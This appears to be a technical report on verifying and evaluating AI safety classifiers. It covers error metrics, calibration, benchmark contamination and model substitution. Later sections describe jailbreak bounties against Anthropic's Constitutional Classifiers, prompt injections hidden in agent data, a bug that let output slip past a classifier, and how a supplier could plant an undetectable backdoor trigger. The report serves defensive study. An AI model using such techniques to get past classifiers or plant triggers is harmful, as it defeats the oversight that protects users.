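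Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token for zkLLM and 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for its own system. Part of the difference comes from a faster GPU, and Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they do not guarantee that the weights stay secret. If these figures carried over to Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, proving one verdict on a 1,000-token conversation would take about 6 minutes with zkLLM and 6 to 9 seconds with Sable. A service with a million such conversations a day would need roughly 70 to 100 GPUs just to compute Sable proofs.

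The operator could instead demand proofs for a random sample after receiving the verdicts. Suppose the supplier secretly uses a cheaper model whose verdicts differ from the declared classifier's on 1% of texts. The chance that 1,000 random checks include none of those texts is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and the proofs would take around two GPU-hours. For any text on which the two models agree, the supplier could still pass the check by running the declared classifier afterwards and proving its verdict. The operator would then have the declared classifier's verdict but wouldn't know that a different model had originally produced it.

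Proofs with weaker guarantees take much less time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a protocol in which the host commits to the model's internal values and then reveals some of them for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. The protocol relies on evidence that different models' internal values can be told apart, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptographic assumptions. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adapts the zero-knowledge approach to commercial LLM services, with the weights fixed at publication, before the host proves anything.

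### Detecting a substituted model from outside

Without the host's cooperation, a customer can only send texts and study the answers. Cai and colleagues tested how well this reveals model substitution, in which a host advertises one model and runs another. A host might do this to save money, for example by using a compressed copy that stores each parameter with fewer bits.

Most of their tests failed to detect compression. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's writing from the compressed copy's were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name revealed at most the model family and the developer, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. Benchmark scores were also too close to tell the models apart. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. A host that recognised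 the benchmark could also send those questions to the original model.

Model equality testing compares many outputs from the service with outputs from the reference model to check whether both could come from the same distribution. It worked better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, it flagged the service about as rarely as it would flag an honest host. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token was the most sensitive method, but it requires a copy of the genuine weights and a host that discloses the probabilities, and differences in hardware and software add noise.

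A classifier's verdict contains much less information than a paragraph of text, so these tests would need more samples. But an operator with a copy of the weights can rerun a random sample of real messages and compare the verdicts, and the host cannot recognise the test in advance. If the weights are secret, the operator can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. That may reveal a change, but it can't show whether the original model was the advertised one.

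Services do not always run the model they advertise. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial hosts, in which 11 of 31 services produced outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. This does not prove fraud, since different inference software can have the same effect. A model could also be substituted at an intermediary like OpenRouter. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) develops a test for such relays that also estimates what share of requests went to a different model.

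### Who has to cooperate

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of security in hosted LLM services, including 50 that proposed defences. Ten of the defences use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers against the provider. Customers cannot adopt any of these ten alone, because the provider has to run the cryptographic protocol, or switch on the enclave and let customers check its attestations. Of the 20 defences against a dishonest or curious provider, customers can deploy six alone. Five of those disguise or withhold sensitive parts of the prompt, and the sixth is model equality testing.

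The review is not exhaustive, and classifying the studies required judgement, but the result is not surprising because only the party that runs a computation can produce a proof of it. Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request.

An operator that wants proof from a hosted classifier therefore has to negotiate for it or choose a supplier that already offers it.

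## How well do tests measure a classifier's errors?

An attested score proves that a classifier got a particular result on one test set. Whether that result predicts the classifier's errors in a live service depends on the test. The operator wants the miss rate and false-block rate for its own users under its own policy, but a test usually measures them on texts that someone else chose and labelled.

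### From labelled texts to error rates

A tester collects texts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs the classifier and compares its verdicts with the labels. The comparison gives the false-block rate, recall (one minus the miss rate) and precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful).

If the classifier returns a score, all three numbers depend on the threshold. This table shows invented results for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts.

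| Threshold | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Recall | False-block rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 950 | 300 | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 850 | 90 | 85% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 650 | 20 | 65% | 2% | 97% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-block rate at every possible threshold. A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single point on this plot.

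Testers often reduce these results to one number. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. F1 combines precision P and recall R at one threshold as 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 0.88 in the middle row. Both numbers help rank classifiers, but an operator cannot use either one alone to calculate how many messages the classifier will miss or wrongly block.

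### Whose policy the labels follow

A label records whether a text breaks a particular policy, and the same text can break one policy and comply with another. Even in a single comparison, the classifiers may be following different policies. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in June 2026, tested guard models from several companies on the same labelled prompts. One of NVIDIA's guards used its standard list of unsafe categories, which includes "Sexual". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy as an input, and the policy Artificial Analysis wrote for it lists a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe message. If both guards followed their policies on such a request, they would disagree, and the test would count one of them as wrong.

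Suppliers sometimes dispute a benchmark's labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a multilingual guard, lists prompts that an English benchmark labels harmful but are safe under the guard's own policy. It reports a raw score and a "de-noised" one. The corrections may be justified, but they bring the test closer to the supplier's policy. An operator with a stricter policy should relabel the disputed prompts before using either score.

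People also disagree about individual texts. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five language models to label each item in a multilingual test set against a written rule, and kept an item only if at least four agreed. Human annotators who labelled a sample agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time on average. Judged by those labels, a typical annotator gets nearly one item in five wrong, so a small difference between two good guards on this test may not show which is better.

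An operator can measure this problem under its own policy by having two people independently label a few hundred of its messages. If they disagree on 10% of them, the policy needs clearer wording before any test of the classifier can be precise.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 0.9 confidence should be correct. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) checked this for nine downloadable guards on 12 public datasets. They took the probabilities each guard assigned to its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them to add up to 1.

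Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 65% of them are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

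Llama Guard 3 had an average error of 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. Its error on individual prompt datasets ranged from 7.6% to 33.4%, so an operator could not have corrected it by subtracting a fixed amount. On the dataset that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, Llama Guard 3 gave most of its verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The guards tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

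Good classification does not guarantee good calibration. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with a calibration error of 34.9%. If an operator sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer and the classifier is highly confident in its wrong verdicts, few of those errors will reach the reviewer.

Operators can improve calibration without retraining the classifier. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The operator needs labelled examples to choose the constant. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped most on responses, while contextual calibration worked better on prompts. Contextual calibration estimates the model's general leaning towards one answer and corrects for it, without labelled examples. Temperature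 scaling does not change the order in which a classifier ranks texts, so the ROC curve stays the same and the classifier separates harmful texts from harmless ones no better than before.

### Recent comparisons of guard models

Artificial Analysis made its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those it tested. It says that it conducted the analysis independently, and it discloses the prompts. It ran every model on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

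- 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written prompts.
- 5,083 from ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic.
- 450 from XSTest, made up of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with alarming words in them.

The headline result is the average of the F1 scores for the three datasets, weighted equally so that ToxicChat does not dominate. Separate charts show each model's recall, latency and the share of safe content it allows. These are more useful than an F1 score alone because they show which kind of error a model makes. The test covered only prompts. An operator who wants to check responses would need another test, and Llama Guard 3's larger calibration error on responses suggests that the results could differ.

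Zhao and colleagues tested 11 existing guards in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese and Turkish. They extracted rules from 17 regional laws and policy documents and generated test queries directly in each language, because translation can lose local expressions. Some queries break or respect a rule fairly openly, while reworded versions put the same violations into professional or bureaucratic language with local details.

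| Guard | Recall, plain | False blocks, plain | Recall, reworded | False blocks, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| BabelGuard 7B | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

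The two best guards had an advantage because they received the relevant rule with each query. The researchers also built BabelGuard themselves and trained it on data from the same process that produced the test. The other guards had to rely on their built-in categories, which probably don't cover the rules about AI developers' duties. Their low recall therefore reflects a mismatch of policies as well as difficulty with languages. The mismatch doesn't explain why Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 0.34 to 0.03 after rewording, since the rules stayed the same.

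*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, gives more direct evidence about the effect of language. Every model family it tested scored highest on the English baseline, where the best reached an F1 of 98.56. The paper calls English results a "deceptive ceiling". An operator whose users write in several languages needs error rates for each language.

Scores also vary widely between English datasets. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service scored 61.4 out of 100 on ToxicChat and 12.1 on WildGuardMix. *Poly-Guard* also found large differences between categories of risk. An operator of a banking assistant should therefore compare guards by their results on fraud rather than by their averages.

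### Test items in the training data

If a classifier was trained on the texts in a test, its score is a poor measure of how well it handles new texts. Anyone can download the popular benchmarks, so this could happen by accident. Developers can search their training data for copies of the test texts. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a search for sequences of words that appeared in both the training data and two agent benchmarks. Short phrases overlapped, as they would in any two collections of English text, but no sequence of ten words did.

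A search for identical words misses paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a check that compares texts by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists). The developers compared each test item with the most similar training item, and the similarity was below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of test items. Both checks suggest that direct copying was not a problem for these guards. Operators cannot repeat the checks for most classifiers, because suppliers rarely publish all their training data.

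Outsiders can instead compare a guard's results on public prompts with its results on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guards. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while the accuracy of one version of IBM's Granite Guardian fell only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the training data, but the experiment doesn't establish this. There were only 145 new prompts, 135 of them harmful, and they may have been harder because many presented the harmful request as business or research.

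A test can also overstate a classifier's accuracy when the training data contains none of the test items. Developers commonly train a guard on one part of a dataset and test it on another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails* describes three versions of a guard, each trained on one of three public datasets, including WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) used WildGuard and ToxicChat for both training and testing. WildGuard and ToxicChat are also two of the three sources in Artificial Analysis's comparison, so a guard trained on them might do better there than on an operator's traffic.

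In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts to train and test simple classifiers on an LLM's internal activity. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. The share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscored a harmful one thus rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

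The drop may occur partly because each dataset has a recognisable style. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Several of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. But the drop also appeared in datasets that contain both kinds, and Fomin does not claim to have proved the cause. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

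Private tests avoid some of these problems. Salesforce's *SFR-Guard* compares guards on a set of public benchmarks and on about 10,000 private examples, drawn partly from its employees' use of its products. Google's ShieldGemma had a slightly higher F1 than WildGuard on the public benchmarks (81.7 against 80.6) but a much lower one on the private examples (74 against 85.5). Salesforce's own guard scored 83.3 on the public benchmarks and 93 on the private examples, which is unsurprising because it was trained on similar internal data. An operator that relied on the public scores to choose between ShieldGemma and WildGuard for this kind of work would have picked the worse one.

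### Accuracy on one kind of harm and on another

Error rates can differ more between kinds of harm than between guards. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on a small collection of tool calls that an LLM agent might make, some of which broke security or privacy policies. The guard flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. Ray then tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. There, the guard flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions and 10% of the users' legitimate tasks. The miss rate tripled, from 15% to 46%, while the false-block rate barely changed.

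Both sets were small, with 60 tool calls in the first and 35 attackers' instructions and 97 user tasks in the second. The 95% confidence interval for a recall of 54% on 35 cases runs from about 38% to 70%. If half of the 60 tool calls were violations, the interval for a recall of 85% would run from about 68% to 94%. The two intervals barely overlap, so recall probably did differ between the sets, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

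The labels may also explain some of the misses. Ray counted every attacker's instruction as a violation because of its source, but gave Llama Guard only the instruction, without the earlier conversation. Some of these instructions would look harmless to anyone who did not know where they came from. Under Meta's policy, a guard that judges content could be right to pass a request to send an email, but an operator who wants to stop prompt injection would still count that as a miss.

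Fomin, of the security company Zenity, found a similar pattern in a much larger collection. He compared Llama Guard with Prompt Guard 2, a Meta detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

| Kind of text | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks flagged | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Instructions hidden in data flagged | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% |

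Llama Guard missed about 3% of harmful requests but nearly 73% of attacks that hid instructions in data. An operator who knew only the first result would expect it to miss far fewer hidden instructions than it did.

### What limits a classifier's accuracy

Ray's theory explains why better software around a classifier cannot make up for poor discrimination. When the information I that the classifier receives and the probabilities of harmful and harmless cases are fixed, each permitted miss rate β has a lowest false-block rate that any rule based on I can achieve, which Ray writes as roc_I(β). This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The best rule compares how likely the observed information would be in a harmful case and in a harmless one, and blocks when the ratio is high enough.

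Combining classifiers or putting a wrapper around them cannot reduce errors below this limit without additional information. If a harmful case and a harmless case look identical to every classifier, the system has to treat them alike.

In one of the paper's experiments, Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls in which the call and the surrounding text were identical and only the source of the instruction differed. The instruction came from the user in one call and from untrusted data in the other. A judge given only the call can do no better than guess. Adding the source helped the larger of two models much more than the smaller. The model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The model with 3 billion parameters reached 56.1% on the same measure, because it usually gave both calls the same score.

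A sandbox can help with accuracy by making it safer to give the classifier more context. An operator may hesitate to send a hosted classifier the whole conversation, the customer's records and the output of every tool, but can give all of that to a confined classifier with less risk of a leak.

An operator should ask a supplier to meet limits on both error rates, such as "at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks". These limits specify a point that the ROC curve has to reach, and AUC does not show whether it does. Ray found that three models with an AUC of about 0.81 had visibly different curves at low false-block rates, the part of the curve that matters to a service with mostly harmless traffic.

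The limit assumes that a block does not affect what comes next, but agents often try something else when a call fails. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a guard. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a guard and in 4 with the 3-billion-parameter model as guard. However, that guard blocked 78% of all calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a second run of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the guard was present, because blocking one call led the agent into a different attack. A test on a fixed list of calls cannot reveal attacks that result from a block.

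### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose that a classifier flags all n harmful texts in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a claimed miss rate below 0.1%, a supplier therefore needs about 3,000 harmful test cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss.

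Few public tests are that large. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so even a perfect result would show only that the miss rate is below about 1.5% for prompts of that kind. Artificial Analysis's version of ToxicChat has about 360 toxic prompts, which would give an upper limit on the miss rate of about 0.8%. Ray's test has 35 instructions from attackers, which would give a limit of about 8%.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the harmful texts the classifier will receive. If a developer generates 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, they may provide little more information than 30 independent cases. A random sample also doesn't represent an attacker who keeps rewriting a request until it passes.

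### When harmful requests are rare

Recall and the false-block rate do not depend on how many of the texts are harmful, provided that the texts within each group stay similar. Precision depends on it heavily. If π is the share of harmful texts, r the recall and f the false-block rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the better of its results in Ray's test, Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, then among a million requests it would flag 850 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 89,910 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 0.94% of its 90,760 flags would be correct.

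| Where the texts come from | Harmful share | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test set with XSTest's mix | 44% | 88% | 0.87 |
| A test set with ToxicChat's mix | 7% | 42% | 0.56 |
| A service with one harmful request in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.94% | 0.02 |

The classifier has the same recall and false-block rate in every row, but its precision falls. An operator who reads "88% precision" in a test report and expects most flags to be right would be badly wrong. F1 falls too, so F1 scores from datasets with different mixes can't be compared directly.

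The mix of harmful and harmless texts also changes what a calibrated score means. If a score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set in which half the texts are harmful, a text with that score is nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. In a service with 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999 that the text is harmful, or a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who wants to read scores as probabilities has to recalibrate them for its own traffic.

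At this recall, half of the flags would be correct only if the false-block rate were about 0.085%, roughly a hundredth of the 9% in the example. The ROC curve shows how much recall the operator would lose by raising the threshold enough to reach that rate.

### Finding misses in live traffic

In the same example, the classifier passes 909,240 of the day's million requests, and 150 of those are misses, or about one in 6,060. A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen passed requests has about an 85% chance of finding no misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 18,000, which would take 100 hours at 20 seconds each.

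When one message in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 606,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 misses, roughly the number needed to estimate total misses to within about 20%. Calculating the miss rate also requires knowing how many harmful messages the classifier caught, which is hard to establish because only one flag in 107 is correct. Random audits are practical when harmful messages are common, but at one in 1,000 they mainly show that misses are not much more frequent than expected.

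Reviewers can find misses faster by reading the messages most likely to be misses. Suppose a second classifier flags 1% of the passed messages, or about 9,090, and these include half of the misses. One in 121 flagged messages is then a miss, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will find about eight.

This does not give the total number of misses, because the other 75 are spread over 900,000 messages that neither classifier flagged. A random sample of 1,000 of those messages would probably contain no misses, and by the 3/n rule that result would be compatible with as many as 2,700 misses in the group. A targeted audit can collect examples and set a lower bound on the number of misses, but only a large random sample can show that the number is not much higher.

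A second classifier may be more useful than the classifier's own scores for choosing which messages to check for misses. If those scores are as extreme as the ones Liu and colleagues observed, many misses will score close to zero, as ordinary messages do. Reviewers can also look for misses in user reports and in conversations where the main model refused to answer.

An operator can also insert its own harmful texts into the live system, marked so that no user or tool acts on them. With 3,000 such texts, it can measure the filter's miss rate on them about as precisely as in an offline test. It will also notice if a broken connection or a wrong setting has disabled the filter. The measured miss rate covers only the kinds of harm the operator thought to include.

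### Shadow runs, updates and drift

*UniGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard model, warns against treating good benchmark results as a guarantee of safety in deployment. An operator can get closer to deployment conditions with a shadow run, a trial on live traffic in which nothing acts on the verdicts. A shadow run measures false blocks well when harmful requests are rare, because almost every flag is then a false block and the share of messages flagged is close to the false-block rate. In the example, the classifier would flag 9.08% of messages, against a true false-block rate of 9%. The operator would learn on the first day, without labelling anything, that the classifier would block about one harmless message in 11.

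Misses are as hard to find in a shadow run as in any other traffic. A shadow run also never blocks anything, so it cannot show what an agent would do after a block. Ray proves that this can matter by describing two systems that behave identically without a guard. After a block, one stops safely and the other tries a new violation. Agent operators therefore also need to test with blocking switched on, in an environment where a successful attack does no damage.

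After an update, the operator can learn more by counting the test texts on which the old and new versions differ than by comparing two averages. Suppose that the old version misses 150 of 1,000 harmful texts and the new one misses 140. If b is the number that only the old version misses and c the number that only the new version misses, McNemar's test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c).

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. If the update fixed 25 misses and introduced 15, the result is (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5, and the improvement could be luck. If it fixed 10 and introduced none, the result is 10, which is strong evidence that the update is better on texts of this kind. The average improves by one percentage point in both cases.

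The operator should also break the results down by category and language. HaloGuard's developers watch for updates that catch more harmful prompts in English but block more harmless ones in other languages. An overall average can hide such a change if most of the test set is in English. The operator should keep some test texts private and change them from time to time, so that they don't end up in a supplier's training data.

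The operator can check whether the traffic has drifted from the test set by training a simple model to tell this month's messages from the test messages, much as Fomin trained one to tell datasets apart. If the operator's model succeeds easily, the test set no longer resembles the traffic, and the operator should label some recent messages and test again. Some differences, such as a new product name, will be harmless.

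Many operators watch the share of messages flagged, since it requires no labels. A sudden change can reveal a broken setting or a new kind of harmless request that the classifier flags. But the share is almost useless for detecting misses. If recall in the example fell from 85% to 60%, the classifier would flag 250 fewer messages a day out of roughly 90,000. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 290 from one day to the next, so the daily count would look normal while misses rose from 150 to 400 a day.

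## What can tests miss when someone wants the classifier to fail?

The tests described so far use fixed texts, but a malicious user can keep rewriting a harmful request until it passes. A supplier, or anyone who can alter the supplier's data or code, can also plant an error in the classifier before the operator receives it. Testers can attack the classifier themselves to look for weaknesses a user might find, but a planted error can be practically impossible to find by testing.

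### Averages and worst cases

A test on random texts estimates the classifier's average miss rate over the distribution they came from, but an attacker needs only one text that passes and can choose it freely. If a test of 3,000 harmful texts finds no misses, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate. At that rate, an attacker who sent 3,000 random harmful texts, which a simple script could do in an afternoon, would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

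Real attackers do better than chance because they learn from each refusal. They can also write kinds of text that almost never appear in the test distribution, and the average miss rate puts no limit on the miss rate for those. If one harmful text in a million is of some unusual kind and the classifier misses every text of that kind, the average rises by only 0.0001 percentage points.

For this reason, developers also use adaptive evaluation, in which testers, called a red team, know something about the defence and adjust their attacks to it. With LLMs, red teams often look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in some field. Anyone who learns such a method can use the guarded model almost as if it were unguarded, whereas a lucky phrasing may work for only one question.

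### Anthropic's 2025 bounty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results from its own red-team tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the response as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. A language model generates training examples from the "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content. For the human tests, the prohibited content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

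Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne, a platform for security testing. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about these weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to the participants. For most of the bounty, it also told them which answers had counted and let them try once more.

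None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. The most serious reports mostly relied on exploiting the scoring method, so some of the answers that counted probably had little practical use.

One reported universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged a response. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error, and an operator's own gateway could contain a similar one.

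The system blocked many harmless requests, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then used many more examples of harmless content to build a version that cost less to run. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

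However, those attempts came from an automated test of classifiers trained only on chemical weapons. No red team had attacked the cheaper version. The bounty result and the low refusal rate therefore come from two different systems, and an operator who credited one product with both would overestimate it.

### How much an unsuccessful search proves

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and calibrated it with the participants' own reports, which may overstate the hours. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule also applies here, and finding none in T hours puts the 95% upper limit on that rate at 3/T per hour. For 4,720 hours, the limit is one per 1,573 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person, which a well-funded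 group could easily put in.

Some hours of testing are also more useful than others. The participants included experienced red-teamers and newcomers, and averaged about 26 hours each. Anthropic counted people as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. A few specialists working for months might find something that 183 people working for a few days each would miss.

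Test results also depend on the attacker's access. The participants could query the system but could not experiment on their own copy of the classifiers. An attacker can download a guard like Llama Guard and run any number of attempts in private, so the operator sees only the one that works. A good result for a hosted classifier is therefore weak evidence that a downloadable one would resist attack.

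Participants also had little reason to continue once they had obtained half the detail an unguarded model would give, since that was enough for payment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might produce stronger attacks. Someone who wants the information itself, or can sell the method, may keep going longer.

A search for universal jailbreaks may also be the wrong test for a particular operator. It suits a classifier meant to block help with weapons, because building a weapon takes many steps and a would-be builder needs reliable answers to most of them. But if an agent can transfer money, a single harmful instruction that the classifier misses may cause all the damage. The agent's operator should ask how many attempts it took to get any one harmful action past the classifier.

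### The 2026 successor

Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe red-teaming four systems at Anthropic, starting with their own implementation of the earlier design.

The second system has an exchange classifier, which judges each response together with its prompt. The third adds a classifier that uses less compute, checks all traffic, and passes about 10% of it to the more accurate one. The production version replaces this first classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from inside the main model. The main model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

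In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
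| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

What a bounty finds depends heavily on who takes part. The bounty on the two-stage system produced no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the production version and found no universal jailbreak. By the 3/T rule, this result is compatible with one universal jailbreak every 579 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. This limit is weaker than the one from the 2025 bounty because the search was shorter.

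The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. At the two-stage system's rate, the average would have been 1.7 and that chance nearly 50%. This is some evidence that the production version is stronger than the last generation, but hardly any that it is stronger than the two-stage system. For the last two systems, the researchers also changed four of the eight questions and the payments, and the four systems did not all guard the same Claude model.

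The evidence on false blocks is much stronger. In a shadow run on live traffic in December 2025, the production version flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with about 44% for the system in the 2025 bounty. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own measurement for the previous generation was 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement over 0.38% therefore comes from comparing different measurements.

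The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so an operator with chemists as customers should measure false blocks on their messages separately. The researchers also report that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, as happened in 2025. So an operator should have its red team attack the whole service, and again after major updates.

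### The undetectability theorem

A backdoor makes a classifier err only when a secret pattern, the trigger, is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well in the bank's tests, but its supplier secretly charges applicants to tell them which insignificant digits to change to get their loans approved. The supplier of a safety classifier could sell the same service to people with harmful requests.

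In the formal definition, the supplier has two procedures. The first trains a classifier h and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to slightly alter any input x, producing an input x′ that h classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues' results depend on what the inspector is allowed to see.

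| | Black-box inspection | White-box inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **What the inspector has** | Answers to any queries it chooses | The weights, the architecture and the training data |
| **Models covered** | Any model | Two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| **Assumption** | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard to solve |
| **What the supplier tampers with** | The model itself | Only the random numbers used in training |

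A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on such functions. The black-box proof uses them to build digital signatures. The supplier adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the component determines the verdict, and otherwise the original classifier does.

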